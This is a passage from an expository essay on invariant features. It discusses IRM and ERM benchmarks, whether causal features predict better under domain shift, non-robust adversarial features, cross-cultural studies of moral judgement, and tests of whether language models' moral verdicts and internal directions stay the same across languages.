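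The other shortcut was an actor's name in a film review. In a small share of the reviews they replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman if the review was positive and Adam Sandler if it was negative. This rule held without exception in one training environment and 85 per cent of the time in the other. They tested each model on unchanged reviews, on reviews with the expected name and on reviews with the wrong one:

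| Method | Unchanged | Expected name | Wrong name | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% | 73.9% |
| IRM, *λ* = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% | 70.4% |

The strong penalty made the model depend much less on the names, but it also made the model worse at judging unchanged reviews. With *λ* = 10, overall accuracy was 74.5 per cent, slightly better than ERM's, but the model still depended heavily on the names. A language model has already learned something about famous actors from other texts, so removing the effect of a name may also remove information that helps it understand a review.

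The average effect of a wrong name also makes the model look closer to invariant than it is. With *λ* = 100, wrong names reduced accuracy by an average of 4.9 points, but the effect varied widely between names. Morgan Freeman's name reduced accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points, while Adam Sandler's raised it on positive reviews by 5.1 points because the model had begun to treat his name as a sign of a good review.

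In all these experiments, the language model that turned the text into numbers was frozen, and ERM and IRM trained only a single linear layer on top of it. The comparison is fair because both methods could adjust the same weights. But a network that is trained in full has many more ways to satisfy the penalty, and some of them resemble the predictor of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which appears invariant only near the training data. An inserted word is also much easier to isolate than a difference in style that runs through a whole text.

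### Images from different sources

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the coloured digits test as part of DomainBed, a much larger comparison in which they trained 45,900 networks. They compared ERM with eight other methods, including IRM, on seven collections of images. Two collections had artificial environments and the other five had natural ones. In one of these five, a network might have to recognise objects in cartoons after training on photographs and other kinds of picture.

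With settings chosen using only the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy and IRM 66.0. No method beat ERM's average by more than a percentage point, however the settings were chosen. With settings chosen on the test environment, IRM averaged 69.2 per cent and ERM 68.9, but IRM led only because of the coloured digits. On the other six collections, it averaged 1.8 points below ERM.

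Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ERM also outperformed all of other researchers' published results on these collections. They attribute this partly to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which is training on altered copies of the images. For example, training on the same cow in several tints makes a network less likely to rely on tint. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features. It also makes a model invariant, but to changes that the researcher already believes are irrelevant, so she doesn't need several environments to discover them.

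*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested IRM and other methods on natural differences between data sources, including some in text. Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training there either.

The methods may have failed to help for several reasons, so these results do not show that invariance is useless. There may have been too few training environments, or no shortcut whose strength varied between them. IRMv1 may have been a poor approximation. The new pictures may also have been unlike anything the network had seen, which can happen even if the rule for labelling them is the same. We cannot tell from a benchmark score which explanation is right.

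Arjovsky and colleagues themselves gave a reason to expect little benefit from invariance on many standard image tasks. The labels usually come from people who describe what they see in a picture. If people do this the same way everywhere, the relation between the whole picture and its label is already stable, and ordinary training has a good chance of learning it from enough varied data. Arjovsky and colleagues expected invariance to help more when the label is not a judgement about the image, as when a model must predict a biopsy result from an X-ray.

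Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that the environment in Colored MNIST changes how an image relates to its label, whereas in their other datasets it probably changes only which images appear. If so, the planted and natural experiments give different results partly because they present different problems.

Grunenwald and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Dranker and colleagues that tested IRM on judging how the meanings of two sentences are related. IRM had limited benefits when the environments were natural genres of text. It did better when the researchers constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

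### Do causes predict better in new places?

A researcher who knows the subject well enough could also choose the causes herself instead of searching for invariance. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The records came from groups that differed naturally, and they evaluated each model on a group it had not been trained on.

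For each task, Nastl and Hardt used existing research to sort the features by causal role. In one task, the model predicts whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the groups differ by race. They counted four of the 25 features as clear causes: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. They classified others, such as obesity and exercise, as arguably causal, because diabetes can affect them too. They listed high blood pressure and heart disease among the effects of diabetes.

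In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only causes, both in the groups they were trained on and in new ones. They also lost less accuracy when tested on a new group, up to the margin of error. Adding effects of the target to the causes improved predictions for new groups. IRM and REx generally did about as well as ordinary methods that used only the causal or arguably causal features. The variables ICP selected were no better than those Nastl and Hardt chose by hand.

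An effect of the target can be a good predictor. If diabetes raises blood pressure in much the same way in every group, blood pressure will help to identify diabetes in a new group, at least if the disease is about as common there. Effects are unreliable when something changes how they depend on the target. The theory guarantees that causes have the lowest *worst-case* error over arbitrarily large changes, but not that they do best when the changes are modest.

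We can calculate how large a change has to be in the two-variable example from the section on theorems, where *X*₁ causes *Y* and *Y* causes *X*₂. The ERM rule gives *X*₁ a weight of 0.0625 and *X*₂ a weight of 0.9375. Suppose that *σ*² stays at 10 but the noise in *X*₂ has a new variance *v*, which was 1 in training. Then the average squared errors are

causal rule: 10

ERM rule: 0.0625² × 10 + 0.9375² × *v* ≈ 0.04 + 0.88*v*

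ERM does better until *v* exceeds about 11. A researcher who expects the noise to double or triple would therefore do better to use both the cause and the effect. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in their simulations, where causal features did best only after a strong shift.

Nastl and Hardt conclude that data of this kind are unlikely to meet the theory's assumptions, though they do not claim to have refuted the theory. They also conclude that people who recommend causal methods should provide real datasets on which the methods succeed.

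*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that they did not check whether the causal features had a stable relation to the target before using them. Several of the causal features had an unstable relation to the target, while some non-causal features had a stable one. This can happen if the records leave out a relevant variable. Suppose age is missing, and former smokers are much older than other people in one group but not in another. Former smoking will then predict diabetes more strongly in the first group, even if smoking has the same effect on everyone.

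The objection is a good one if we treat the experiment as a test of invariance, because Nastl and Hardt selected features for being causes, not for being stable. But it also weakens the link between stability and causation. If stable features in ordinary records are often not causes, and vice versa, then a feature's stability gives a researcher some reason to use it for prediction but little reason to think it is a cause.

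### How likely is a reversal?

The size of the change also helps explain why IRM looks so much better with planted shortcuts, since differences between natural sources may never be as large. Arjovsky and colleagues made colour indicate the wrong label nine times out of ten in their test, and Grunenwald and colleagues reversed most of their shortcuts completely.

Suppose every new batch of text either resembled the training data or had its shortcut fully reversed. We can then use the results of Grunenwald and colleagues to work out how likely a reversal must be before IRM has the higher expected accuracy. For film plots in which the label produced the shortcut, IRM lost 2.2 points without a reversal and gained 58.1 with one. It is the better choice if the probability of a reversal is above

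2.2 / (2.2 + 58.1) ≈ 4 per cent.

For news articles with a shortcut created by selection, IRM lost 4.5 points and gained 8.0, so the threshold is 36 per cent. The other seven cases fall between these two. A researcher who cares most about avoiding disasters might accept IRM's lower accuracy even if she thinks a reversal is less likely than the threshold.

An experiment with a planted shortcut can show that a method ignores an unstable feature when one is present and the environments reveal it, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory. Natural data are better for testing whether a method helps with a particular kind of problem, but the results apply only to the changes that happened to occur between the sources. If none of Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks included a severe change, their results are weak evidence about what would happen under one.

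### Predictive features that people cannot see

People could recognise the features in these experiments, and the unreliable ones were often natural properties, such as colour and text length, rather than contrived ones like "grue". By contrast, the hidden features behind many adversarial examples, discussed in the first section, look like meaningless noise to people but predict labels well.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes robust from non-robust features. If the label *Y* is +1 or −1, a feature *f* is useful when the average of *Y* × *f* is above zero, so that *f* tends to have the same sign as the label. A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero after an adversary alters every image, within a small limit, in the way that lowers *Y* × *f* the most. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images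 but not on the altered ones.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network could learn from these features alone. They altered a picture of a dog, for example, until an existing network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". To a person, it was a mislabelled picture of a dog. In one set of altered pictures, they assigned the new labels so that only the non-robust features could predict them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes a second set in which the visible features also predicted the new labels, but relying on them would give wrong answers on normal pictures. Networks trained on either set still learned to classify normal pictures. Buckner describes a further experiment in which removing the non-robust features made networks harder to fool but less accurate on natural images.

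*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) notes that this account also explains why an altered picture that fools one network often fools others, since different networks can use the same features. But according to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, some altered pictures contain no such feature and only exploit a blind spot in one network. So we cannot infer from a network's strange answer that it has detected a pattern too subtle for people to see.

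Ilyas and colleagues show that a feature can look gerrymandered and still be projectible, at least to new images of the same kind. This counts against using human intuition as the only test of which features to trust. Quine's evolutionary argument gives us some reason to trust the similarities we notice, but no reason to think we notice all the useful ones.

Their experiments are less helpful with Goodman's riddle. The new images came from the same collections as the training images, so testing on them is like examining more emeralds before *t*, a test that "grue" would also pass. Finding out whether non-robust features also hold across environments would require testing them on images from other sources.

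Buckner suggests two ways to investigate whether such a feature belongs to the objects in the picture or is an artefact of the network. The first is to train many kinds of network on the same data. If they all find the feature, it is less likely to be a product of any one method, although networks with similar designs may share the same artefacts. The second is to intervene. Buckner gives the example of a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees regularly gave him a migraine, with a jagged pattern across his vision. The pattern was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, but medicine that removed the pattern would not have changed the forest.

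An adversary who alters images also creates a new environment. A non-robust feature fails there by definition, because the adversary can change the feature without changing what a person would call the object. Whether to discard the feature depends on how people will use the model. A laboratory that takes all its own images may reasonably keep it for accuracy. The makers of a self-driving car have more reason to give it up, since researchers have used a few stickers to make a network classify a stop sign as a yield sign.

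## Cross-cultural studies: which moral features are shared

Societies differ in religion, law, wealth and how people get their food, so a researcher can treat them as environments and run an invariance test on moral judgement. The target *Y* is how good or bad people say an act is. A feature is a property of the act, for example that it helped a relative or that the person did it on purpose. In the sense used so far, a feature is invariant if acts with it receive the same average judgement in every society. Anthropologists and psychologists usually run a weaker test of whether the feature moves judgement in the same direction everywhere. Several features seem to pass this weaker test, but few come close to passing the stronger one.

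### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for features with a shared direction in anthropologists' written records. They started from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. Game theorists, who study mathematically how one person's best choice depends on what others do, have distinguished several such problems. Curry and colleagues derived seven kinds of behaviour from this work and predicted that people in every culture would consider each one good.

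The researchers used a large archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from a random sample of 60 societies in six regions, and recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Only 761 paragraphs did, but some covered several behaviours, which gave 962 observations. All but one of these presented the behaviour as good. The exception concerned the Chuuk, Pacific islanders who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated by others. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as approving of respect for property.

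| Behaviour | Observations of approval | Societies with approval, of 60 | Share of societies that could still disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 | 6% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 | 7% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 43 | 7% |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 | 9% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 | 8% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 | 28% |
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 | 5% |

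The last column is calculated from the one before it. If a share *p* of all societies disapproved, a random sample of *n* independent societies would contain none of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The column gives the *p* for which this probability is 5 per cent. Even when none of 54 sampled societies disapproves, a few others could, and many others could when the sample is only nine.

The study may overstate agreement, because coders had to count the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval, and words like "theft" already carry a judgement. Indifference to bravery would also probably go largely unrecorded in paragraphs about ethics, although Curry and colleagues report that they noticed no case of explicit indifference. The study also understates agreement in some ways. More of the seven values turned up in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (*r* =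 0.43), so many of the missing values were probably just not recorded. Fairness was rare partly because coders counted only the division of something in dispute, not general praise for sharing.

The features are also very abstract. Nearly all the societies respected property in some form, but they varied considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. Curry and colleagues include adopting local conventions among their examples of helping one's group. Two societies with opposite conventions could both approve of that, so a feature defined this way can be invariant even if they agree about no particular act.

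Curry and colleagues also could not measure how strongly a society held a value. They had the impression that family came before group in some societies and after it in others, and that the duty of revenge sometimes gave way to the wish for peace within the group. Under their theory, which allows for such conflicts, people condemn cooperative behaviour only when it gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another to rob a bank. The psychologist Paul Bloom wrote in a published comment on the article that he was uncertain what would falsify the theory. He added that people also moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, which seem to have little to do with cooperation. If he is right, all seven features could be shared and still not help predict how people judge many acts.

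Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by counting words by computer. They listed words associated with each of the seven values and calculated how often these occurred in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. The frequencies differed little between eight regions of the world, and region accounted for less than 6 per cent of the variation in any value.

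A count of family words shows that a paragraph discusses families, but not that anyone approves of helping them. It therefore tests whether the feature is distributed the same way everywhere, which is the kind of invariance that background colour had in the cow and camel example. The counts also matched human readers' judgements poorly. Human coders had marked 138 paragraphs from the original 60 societies as expressing family values. A statistical model based on the word counts picked out 110 of these, along with 469 that the coders had not marked. The model also detected fairness in 58 per cent of the 60 societies, compared with 15 per cent for human readers.

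Alfano and colleagues also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found apparent counterexamples. One ethnographer reported that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and admire healers instead. Among the Pashtun, adults encouraged children to steal and took a successful theft as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as ones where one of the seven values outweighs another, such as courage over property. That is plausible for the thefts, but the report on the !Kung San does not obviously describe a competing value. It might instead show that fighting is only one form of bravery.

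### The same order, different strengths

Experimenters can ask people directly how they weigh conflicting values. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 people's answers to three versions of the trolley problem. In each version, a runaway railway car will kill five people unless a man acts in a way that kills one.

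- **Switch.** The man can divert the car to a side track, where it will hit one person. This death is a side effect, since the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty.
- **Loop.** The side track leads back to the five, and they survive only because the one person's body stops the car.
- **Footbridge.** The man has to push a large person off a bridge into the path of the car.

Averaged over countries, 81 per cent of participants endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. In an earlier project with smaller samples, described by Awad and colleagues, endorsement was higher for Switch than for Loop in 17 of 19 countries, and the difference in the other two could easily have been due to chance.

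The three versions roughly separate two features of the act. Going from Switch to Loop makes the death a means of saving the five, though many people find it hard to say whether the man in Loop intends the death. Going from Loop to Footbridge adds physical force against the victim. Among countries with larger samples, national differences in the gap between Switch and Loop faded, as expected if they were mostly sampling error, while differences in the gap between Loop and Footbridge grew. So the effect of using someone as a means may be nearly invariant in both direction and strength, whereas the effect of physical force is invariant only in direction.

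Overall willingness to sacrifice someone varied widely between countries. People in the United States were much more likely to endorse it than people in China or Japan. A researcher could therefore use these results to predict the order of the three cases in a forty-third country, but not whether most people there would approve of pushing the large person. Approval of pushing averaged 51 per cent, so even small differences between countries can change the majority's verdict. The verdict may also change over time, since Awad and colleagues cite evidence that people born more recently are more willing to accept sacrifices like the one in Footbridge.

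The participants were visitors to a popular website. Of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were younger than 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. Young, college-educated men who enjoy online moral puzzles may resemble one another more than they resemble their compatriots, in which case the 42 environments differ less than the countries themselves do. Researchers have started to study people outside this group. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among a horticultural population in Nicaragua.

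The same website had already produced a larger study, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018), about whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't save everyone. The study drew on 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories and found three broad clusters of countries. According to Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, the Western cluster included the United States and much of Europe but also Kenya and South Africa, while the Eastern one included China, Japan and South Korea. Robohub's *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed?* reports that people in the third, Southern cluster had a stronger tendency to spare the young over the old, especially compared with the Eastern one.

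Robohub also reports that preferences did not differ markedly between demographic groups among the 491,921 people who gave demographic information. A researcher who used those groups as environments would have found the preferences fairly stable, and would have discovered how much they vary only by comparing cultures. Similarly, re-sorting the coloured digits changed which feature looked invariant.

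### How much intentions matter

In Los Angeles, as in most places where psychologists work, people think it much worse to harm someone on purpose than by accident. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested whether this is true everywhere. They told stories to 322 people in ten societies: eight small-scale ones (including hunter-gatherers and herders), Los Angeles, and Storozhnitsa, a rural Western community.

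In the stories, a person struck someone, poisoned a well, took another's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions he meant to do it, which was either stated or implied. In others he did it by accident or had a reason to avoid it. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether he deserved punishment and what others would think of him, each on a five-point scale.

Across all the societies, the odds of a judgement one step harsher were about five times as high for an intentional act as for an unintentional one. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo, too small to distinguish reliably from no effect. The effect of intention was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect on the Fijian island of Yasawa or among the Himba of Namibia. Even for poisoning a well, which participants judged the most harmful of the four acts,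 intention made little or no difference in some societies.

Barrett and colleagues also told stories about a man who struck someone but had a possible excuse. In virtually all the societies, people largely excused him if he was defending himself or had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. People in Los Angeles were also much more lenient if he was insane or had misunderstood what was happening, but in Yasawa neither excuse helped. No society excused the man because he believed that hitting weak people was good for them.

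Barrett and colleagues conclude that people everywhere take some account of a person's reasons for acting, but that no single rule describes how. The broad feature "had a good enough reason" therefore looks shared, while the specific feature "did it on purpose" doesn't. People in Los Angeles also sometimes ignore intentions, for example when judging speeding. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* likewise notes that people everywhere judge some acts only by what happened. Societies might therefore share the rule that intention matters in some contexts but differ over which ones.

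Some moral features are shared across cultures even though few people would defend them as moral principles. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found evidence that people condemn a wrong less if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it. A model trained to predict moral judgements could use distance as a feature in all these societies.

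### Do the answers mean the same thing?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2016), in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, doubted that Barrett and colleagues had shown any variation in moral judgement. He thought it unlikely that "bad person" or "on purpose" has an equivalent in every language close enough for numerical comparison. The Yasawans had given all four acts similarly mild ratings, and he suggested that they might have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. He also noted that the theft in the story was between strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know one another.

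Barrett replied that differences in interpretation might account for some or even all of the variation, and that his team had chosen to collect comparable data on many societies before trying to explain them. The study itself provides some evidence against Sperber's suggestion. The Yasawans gave milder ratings when the man acted in self-defence or to put out a fire, so they were using the scale to distinguish between at least some acts, though this does not settle how they understood the other stories.

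Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe how easily an outsider can misread such answers. In Madagascar, people expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. The same people understand very well that intention affects blame, even in cases of incest, though their expectation of catastrophe can look like a morality that ignores intention. Astuti and Bloch argue that these people are thinking about two questions at once, who is to blame and what would become of society. An interviewer who asked only how bad the act was could not tell which question they had answered.

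Psychologists use a test called measurement invariance to check whether a questionnaire works in the same way in different groups. They assume that a hidden trait, such as concern for fairness, affects a person's answers to several questions. For question *i* in country *g*,

answer = *τᵢg* + *λᵢg* × trait + error.

The loading *λ* is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the intercept *τ* is the average answer of someone whose trait is at zero. After checking that the same questions belong together in each country, psychologists test whether the loadings are equal. If they are, psychologists can compare relationships, such as whether concern for fairness rises with age by the same amount in each country. Comparing the countries' average levels of concern also requires equal intercepts.

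This is the same kind of invariance test as in machine learning, with the trait as the feature and the answer as the target. If the loadings and intercepts are equal across countries, people with the same level of the trait give the same average answer in every country. Unlike a machine learning feature, the trait can't be observed, so the psychologist has to infer it from the same answers she is checking.

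Suppose that people in two countries care equally about fairness, and that three questions about it each have a loading of 1. The first row gives the average answers in country A, and the others give three possibilities for country B:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Equal intercepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3 | 3 | 3 | |
| B, accurate translation | 3 | 3 | 3 | Pass |
| B, question 3 mistranslated | 3 | 3 | 4 | Fail |
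| B, everyone answers one point higher | 4 | 4 | 4 | Pass |

The test catches the mistranslation because one question is out of line with the others. It misses the habit of giving high answers because adding 1 to every intercept has the same effect as adding 1 to everybody's trait, so the psychologist would conclude that people in country B care more about fairness. In general, the test can't detect a bias that raises each answer in proportion to its loading. To tell a habit of answering from a difference in values, she needs outside evidence, such as how people in the two countries answer unrelated questions.

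The three ratings used by Barrett and colleagues were correlated, which is some reason to think they measured one thing. But the same rating could express different degrees of condemnation in Yasawa and Los Angeles. It is easier to compare which act people condemn more than how strongly they condemn it. A habit of choosing high or low answers shifts the ratings of accidental and intentional acts alike, so subtracting one from the other removes the effect, unless answers cluster at the end of the scale. This is a good reason to trust the shared order of the trolley cases more than the national percentages.

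Psychologists wrote the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to compare moral concerns across cultures. As Kara-Yakoubian (2024) explains in *Decoding morality across cultures*, it is meant to measure five concerns that its underlying theory treats as universal: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A questionnaire could measure five concerns in the same way everywhere and still miss values that every society shares. Curry and colleagues complain that this one contains nothing about reciprocity, and that the theory has no separate place for family duty, bravery or property.

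The theory now has six foundations. *Separate and unequal*, a 2026 paper, lists equal treatment and reward in proportion to contribution as two domains, where the original questionnaire had only fairness. Atari's *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* describes an early step in developing the 2023 revised questionnaire. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The researchers wrote questions covering all six foundations and tried them on 840 people from the United States and India. They then used exploratory factor analysis, a method for finding groups of questions that people tend to answer alike.

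Splitting fairness into two traits could help with measurement invariance. Suppose people in one country think of fairness mainly as equal shares, and people in another think of it mainly as getting what one has earned. A question about equal shares would then have a high loading on fairness in the first country and a low one in the second. If equality were a separate trait, the question could have the same loading on it in both countries. A single fairness score, like total cholesterol, would combine things that need separate variables. Factor analysis of a combined sample can suggest the split, but researchers must then test separately whether the loadings and intercepts are equal across countries.

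### Galton's problem

Doubts about measurement mostly make it hard to show that societies differ. A separate problem weakens the evidence that they agree. Societies inherit customs from common ancestors and copy them from neighbours, so 60 societies are not 60 independent trials. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton.

Imagine 60 societies in six regions, with ten in each. Let *ρ* be the correlation between two societies in the same region, where 0 means that knowing one tells us nothing about the other and 1 means that they always agree. Assume that societies in different regions are independent. A standard formula for the effective number of independent societies is then

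60 / (1 + 9*ρ).

We can use this number to recalculate how many societies might disapprove of some behaviour even though all 60 in the sample approve. The results are approximate, because the formula was designed for averages:

| Correlation within a region | Effective number of societies | Share that could still disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 24% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

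Studying more societies from the same regions barely helps. If the correlation between societies in the same region is 0.5, increasing the sample from 60 societies to 256 raises the effective number only from 10.9 to 11.7, and it could never exceed 12. The same was true of the thousand hospitals that differed in only one respect.

Curry and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by taking their 60 societies from a standard sample that anthropologists designed to keep related societies from dominating the results. They acknowledge that this does not completely solve it. Their best evidence that the seven values were not merely inherited within regions is that the values turned up about equally often in all the regions, apart from a gap in the data on dividing resources. If people inherited or copied the values, they must have done so a very long time ago or over great distances.

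They also recommend statistical methods that correct for relatedness, which would let anthropologists use the whole archive. Such a method estimates how well one could predict a society's values from those of its neighbours and of peoples who speak related languages, then looks for patterns in what those predictions leave unexplained. Alfano and colleagues did use the whole archive, but their tests of regional differences treated the 9,653 paragraphs as separate observations, although many described the same society and some came from the same book. The tests therefore overstate the statistical significance of those differences. This barely affects their main finding, that the regional differences were small, but the 196 extra societies add less support for universality than 196 independent societies would.

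Correcting for relatedness would still leave other faults in the record. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that databases coded from ethnographies often have systematic gaps and do not sample cultures representatively. For example, if ethnographers tended to omit customs they found ordinary, the omissions would be similar in every region, and adjusting for neighbours would not reveal them.

Galton's problem also affects explanations of why societies differ. Awad and colleagues found that people were more willing to endorse a sacrifice in countries where it is easy to make new friends and leave old ones. The correlations across countries were 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. They suggest that approving of sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy, which is a greater disadvantage where friends are hard to replace. The correlation held when they controlled for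 wealth, religiosity and individualism, none of which measures common history. The correlation also came mostly from Asian countries, several of which have influenced one another for centuries. A few historical differences between groups of countries could produce the same correlation even if friendship had no effect on moral judgement.

Even with a perfect correction for shared history, cross-cultural studies can't vary the species, because every society is human. Curry and colleagues attribute the seven values partly to instincts that evolved long before any of these cultures existed. If they are right, the values could be invariant across all human societies because the societies share a species. Sampling more cultures would not answer the philosophical question of whether such evolved agreement could also be evidence of a moral fact.

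## Language models: do moral features stay the same across languages and contexts?

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, and many can answer questions in dozens of languages. A researcher can ask one model the same moral question in English, Hindi and Arabic and, unlike an anthropologist interviewing people, can also measure what happens inside the model. She can therefore test whether the model gives the same judgement in each language, and separately whether the same internal feature produces it.

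A model could reach the same verdict in two languages through different internal computations, and it could use the same feature in both languages but reach different verdicts. Suppose a feature has the value 3 for wrong acts and 1 for acceptable ones when the prompt is in English, and the model condemns any act with a value above 2. If Hindi prompts lower every value by 2, wrong acts get 1 and acceptable acts get −1, so the model condemns nothing, even though the feature still separates the two kinds of act as well as before. In measurement invariance terms, the feature's loading is the same but its intercept has changed.

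### The same question in different languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on four collections of moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Two collections were originally in English and one in Chinese, and the researchers translated these into the other languages. The fourth, UNIMORAL, contains judgements that speakers of each language gave separately.

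The scores are weighted F1, which measures how well the models' verdicts agree with the human answers, with 1 being perfect. On UNIMORAL, the score was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On the Chinese collection, models did best in Russian (0.51) and no better in Chinese than in English.

When a translated question keeps its original human answer, a different score in another language means that some of the model's verdicts changed. The UNIMORAL scores are harder to interpret because a model that understands Hindi poorly will often disagree with Hindi speakers, even if it uses the same moral features in Hindi as in other languages.

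The models' written reasoning varied less. Farid and colleagues had a second model divide each explanation from their most accurate model, Qwen-3.5-27B, among ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, had the largest share in five languages, between 0.38 and 0.56. Deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, had the largest share in Hindi, at 0.38. An expert checked 40 explanations, half in English and half in Hindi, and mostly agreed with the second model.

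This convergence is very abstract, like the agreement of 60 societies that property deserves respect. Two explanations can both weigh consequences but disagree about which ones matter. The explanations are also text the model produced, so they are weak evidence about which internal feature led to the verdict.

Farid and colleagues also looked for single values that predicted the verdicts. In 264,897 decisions on translated questions, words about care made a verdict of "permissible" more likely in four of the six languages. On UNIMORAL, care did not predict the models' choices in any language. But there the researchers measured care by the human annotators' answers to a questionnaire, not by the words in the question, which may explain the difference.

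### When the facts are left open

Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested one explanation of why judgements differ across languages. People who live with corrupt officials may talk about bribery differently, and a model could learn this from their language. He gave six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, 39 short stories in nine languages from Danish to Bengali. The models rated how acceptable an act was on a scale from 1 to 5.

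Fifteen stories stated outright that an institution had failed, fifteen matching stories left open whether it had, and nine control stories were about private matters such as deceiving a friend. For each story, Powdthavee averaged the ratings in each of the nine languages and then calculated the standard deviation of those averages. This divergence between languages was significantly larger for the ambiguous stories than for the controls (*p* = 0.007), but the explicit stories did not differ significantly from the controls (*p* = 0.14).

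His main prediction was that ambiguous stories would diverge more than explicit ones. The difference was in that direction but was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086). He suggests that naming corruption triggers a uniform response, which models learn when developers train them to give acceptable answers.

The wording may also have contributed. Each explicit or control story had two renderings in every language, but each ambiguous story had only one. Averaging two renderings tends to cancel the quirks of each, so the ambiguous stories, which were not averaged this way, could look more divergent than they are.

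The differences also did not clearly follow the quality of institutions. The correlation between two languages' moral divergence and the institutional distance between their countries was 0.16 for the ambiguous stories, which could easily be chance. It rose to 0.52 without Chinese, but Powdthavee made that exclusion only after seeing the results, and he treats the higher figure as a hypothesis for another study. The effects of language were also small. In an earlier experiment with only explicit and control stories, language accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in ratings.

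A real effect of ambiguity could arise even if the models use the same moral features in every language. If a story does not say whether officials are honest, a model may assume that they are when the prompt is in Danish and that they are not when it is in Hindi. The same moral rule about bribes would then produce two different ratings. To find out whether the rule or the assumption changed, a researcher would have to ask the model about the assumption separately or look inside the model.

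The language a model reasons in can also affect its moral verdicts. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) varies it separately from the language of the question and describes cases in which this changed the verdict. The paper estimates the bias from translation at less than 0.025 standard deviations, compared with effects above 1.6, so bad translation is unlikely to be the main cause.

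### Fitting a direction in one language and trying it in another

To look inside a model, researchers use its hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer of the network. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, took pairs of texts that differ in a value, such as a harmless request and a harmful one. If *h*₊ and *h*₋ are the hidden states for the two texts, the direction for that value is

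*v* = average of (*h*₊ − *h*₋).

The direction *v* classifies a new pair correctly if *v* · (*h*₊ − *h*₋) is above zero, which would happen half the time by chance. To measure transfer from English to Swahili, researchers fit *v* on English pairs and test it on Swahili pairs. They count the transfer as successful if the English direction does at least as well as a direction fitted on Swahili.

A linear probe is similar, but it learns a cutoff *b* as well as weights *w*, and assigns a text to the positive class if *w* · *h* is above *b*. In the Hindi example, the English direction would classify every pair correctly, because a shift that affects all Hindi texts equally cancels when we subtract one text's *h* from the other's. But a probe with the English cutoff would classify every Hindi act as acceptable. A high score on pairs therefore shows that the direction transfers, but not that the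 model would classify individual acts the same way in both languages.

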